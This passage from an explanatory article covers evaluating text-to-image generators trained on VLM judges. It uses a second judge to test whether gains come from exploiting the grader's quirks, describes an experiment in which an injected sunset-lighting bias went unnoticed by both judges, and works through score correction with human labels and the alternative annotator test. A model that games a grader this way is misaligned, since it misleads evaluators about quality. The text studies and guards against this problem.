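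The size of the gain also depends on the starting point. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium started at 12.4% in this study, but at 19.6% in *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*, published that November, which used half of the same prompts and 28 denoising steps per image instead of 10. Some of the apparent learning in a training curve may be recovery from weak settings.

### The same gains under a second judge

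The November paper, whose method is called Hindsight Twins, did use a second judge. During training, a critic (Qwen3-VL-32B) looks at each image and names the error, such as three monkeys where the prompt asked for four. It then writes a fuller description of the scene, leaving a gap for the number. The training program fills the gap once with "four" and once with "three", and trains the generator only on the difference between the two versions.

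The official judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, belongs to the same family as the critic, so a generator might score well by learning that family's quirks. The researchers therefore put the same questions to InternVL3.5-38B, an open model from another developer, and took the same geometric mean. Each row below gives both judges' scores for the same version of the generator.

| Generator | Official judge | Gain | Second judge | Gain |
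|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 33.9 → 44.7 | +10.8 | 50.4 → 59.2 | +8.8 |
| Qwen-Image-2512, separate training prompts | 31.8 → 49.0 | +17.2 | 48.8 → 62.8 | +14.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 19.6 → 30.7 | +11.1 | 35.4 → 47.9 | +12.5 |
| FLUX.2-klein-base-4B | 23.5 → 25.4 | +1.9 | 40.9 → 43.9 | +3.0 |

(In the second row, the generator trained on 800 newly written prompts and the test used all 800 official ones. In the other rows, half of the official prompts served for training and half for testing.)

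Under the second judge, InternVL, Qwen-Image kept most of its gain and the other two generators kept all of theirs, although FLUX's gain is small enough to be mostly chance. If the gains had come from exploiting the Qwen family's quirks, they should have shrunk consistently under InternVL, and they did not. GenEval's detector, a quite different kind of grader, also scored all three trained generators higher, by 1.1 to 6.8 points. Together, these results are much better evidence than a single score from the training grader.

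The two judges agree on whether the generator improved but not on how good it is. For the same images from the untrained Qwen-Image, one gives a score of 33.9 and the other 50.4. Only human labels could show which score is more accurate.

### Blind spots that two judges share

A second judge helps only where its errors differ from the first judge's. Suppose the official judge wrongly passes 100 of 1,000 bad images, and the second judge also has a false-accept rate of 10%. If their errors are unrelated, the second judge will pass about 10 of those 100, so requiring both judges to pass an image removes most of the false accepts. If both miss the same kinds of fault, the second judge might pass 60 of the 100, and their agreement would be weaker evidence that an image is good than it appears.

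Some overlap is likely because VQA models learn from similar collections of images and captions, and developers often build on one another's work. InternVL3.5-38B has its own vision component, but its language component comes from the Qwen3 family, as does the official judge's.

Both judges seem to score verb relations too low. On the untrained Qwen-Image-2512, the official judge gave them 33.9% and the second judge 40.5%, whereas people in Kamath and colleagues' study accepted 71.1% for the earlier version of Qwen-Image. The comparison is loose because the generators differ and there are only 86 verb questions, but the newer version probably didn't get that much worse. Someone with only the two judges' scores would see rough agreement and conclude that the generator is bad at verbs.

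Two judges can also miss the same thing because they answer the same questions. In one Hindsight Twins experiment, the researchers told the critic to describe every scene in warm sunset light and deliberately let part of that rewriting into the training. Sunset lighting rose from 2.2% of Stable Diffusion's images to 95.4%. The official score still climbed from 19.6 to 28.2, and the second judge's from 35.4 to 46.4. Neither judge was necessarily wrong, because a sunset doesn't contradict "four brown monkeys". A user would notice at once that nearly every image had a sunset, but none of the judges' questions covered lighting. The researchers found the change only because they had InternVL answer separate questions about lighting.

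### Correcting a score with human labels

People can label a small random sample by hand to see how far off a grader is and correct its score on a much larger set. Suppose a grader passes 5,000 of 10,000 images from one generator, for a score of 50%. The grader then scores another 400 images from the same generator, and people label those by hand.

| | Grader passes | Grader fails |
|---|---|---|
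| People say right | 152 | 8 |
| People say wrong | 36 | 204 |

One correction inverts the formula for the reported score, r = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)a. The grader failed 8 of the 160 right images, so m = 5%, and it passed 36 of the 240 wrong ones, so a = 15%. This gives

p = (r − a) / (1 − m − a) = (0.50 − 0.15) / 0.80 = 43.75%

The other correction uses the average difference between people and the grader instead of the error rates. In the sample of 400 images, people passed 160 and the grader passed 188, so the grader's pass rate was 7 percentage points too high. Subtracting that from 50% gives 43%. Statisticians have long used such difference estimators in surveys. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed the idea for machine-made labels under the name prediction-powered inference.

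The hand labels alone also give an estimate of 40% (160 out of 400). The methods differ in precision.

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Hand labels alone | 40.0% | ±4.8 points |
| Inverting the formula | 43.8% | ±3.9 points |
| Subtracting the average difference | 43.0% | ±3.3 points |

The last method's margin of error comes from two sources. The human label minus the grader's label is 1 for 8 images, −1 for 36 and 0 for the rest, so the variance of the difference is 44/400 − 0.07², or 0.105. Dividing by 400 gives 0.00026. The score on the 10,000 images adds 0.25/10,000, or 0.000025. The square root of the total is 0.017, or 1.7 points, and 1.96 times that is 3.3 points. To get the same precision from hand labels alone, people would have to label about 830 images. The grader's own score of 50% has a margin of only 1 point, even though the score is wrong.

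The difference method also works on fractional scores such as Soft-TIFA's, whereas the inverted formula needs a pass or a fail.

Neither method makes a bad grader useful. The difference method is more precise than hand labels alone only if the differences between the grader's scores and the labels vary less than the labels do. In the audit, people passed 93.1% of Gemini's images, so the variance of the labels was about 0.064. GenEval's scores differed from people's labels on at least 17.7% of the images, so the variance of the differences was at least 0.146. Adding GenEval's scores would therefore make the estimate less precise. Later versions of the method avoid this by giving the grader less weight when its scores track human labels poorly.

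The human labels must also be for outputs from the generator under test, because a grader's error can differ between generators. Soft-TIFA's whole-prompt scores are about 7 points too high on average across Kamath and colleagues' eight generators. Subtracting 7 from Gemini's score of 44.6% would give 37.6%, still well above the 31.0% that people gave it. A generator that has been trained on a grader's scores needs new labels, because the training may have changed the grader's error rates.

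New human labels would cost far less than the training they would check. Ghosh and colleagues paid 60 cents per annotation. At that rate, having three people judge 400 of the images behind the 92.6% figure would cost $720. Ping and colleagues' main experiments took about 90,000 GPU hours.

### Testing whether a judge can replace an annotator

Correcting a judge's score does not show whether the judge is good enough to label images in a person's place. A judge can look better than the annotators simply because it is compared with the majority verdict, which is steadier than the target used for the annotators. The alternative annotator test, which Calderon, Reichart and Dror proposed in 2025 for language-model judges, avoids this problem by comparing the judge and the annotators with the same target.

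With three annotators, the test sets each one aside in turn and compares, for each image, how well the judge and that annotator agree with the other two. The judge gets a small allowance, usually between 0.1 and 0.2, because it is cheaper than a person. The judge passes if it does well enough against at least half of the annotators.

For example, suppose the judge and the first annotator do equally well on 80 of 100 images, the annotator does better on 12, and the judge does better on 8. The judge trails by 4 points, which is within an allowance of 10. But the standard error of that difference is about 4.5 points, so the result could easily be luck and the judge does not pass. With 200 images and the same proportions, the standard error falls to 3.1 points and the judge passes against this annotator.

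The result depends on who the annotators are, since careless ones are easy to match. In its simplest form, the test also treats false accepts and false rejects alike. A judge could pass by making no more mistakes than a person, even if all of its mistakes were false rejects, and it would then score a very good generator too low.
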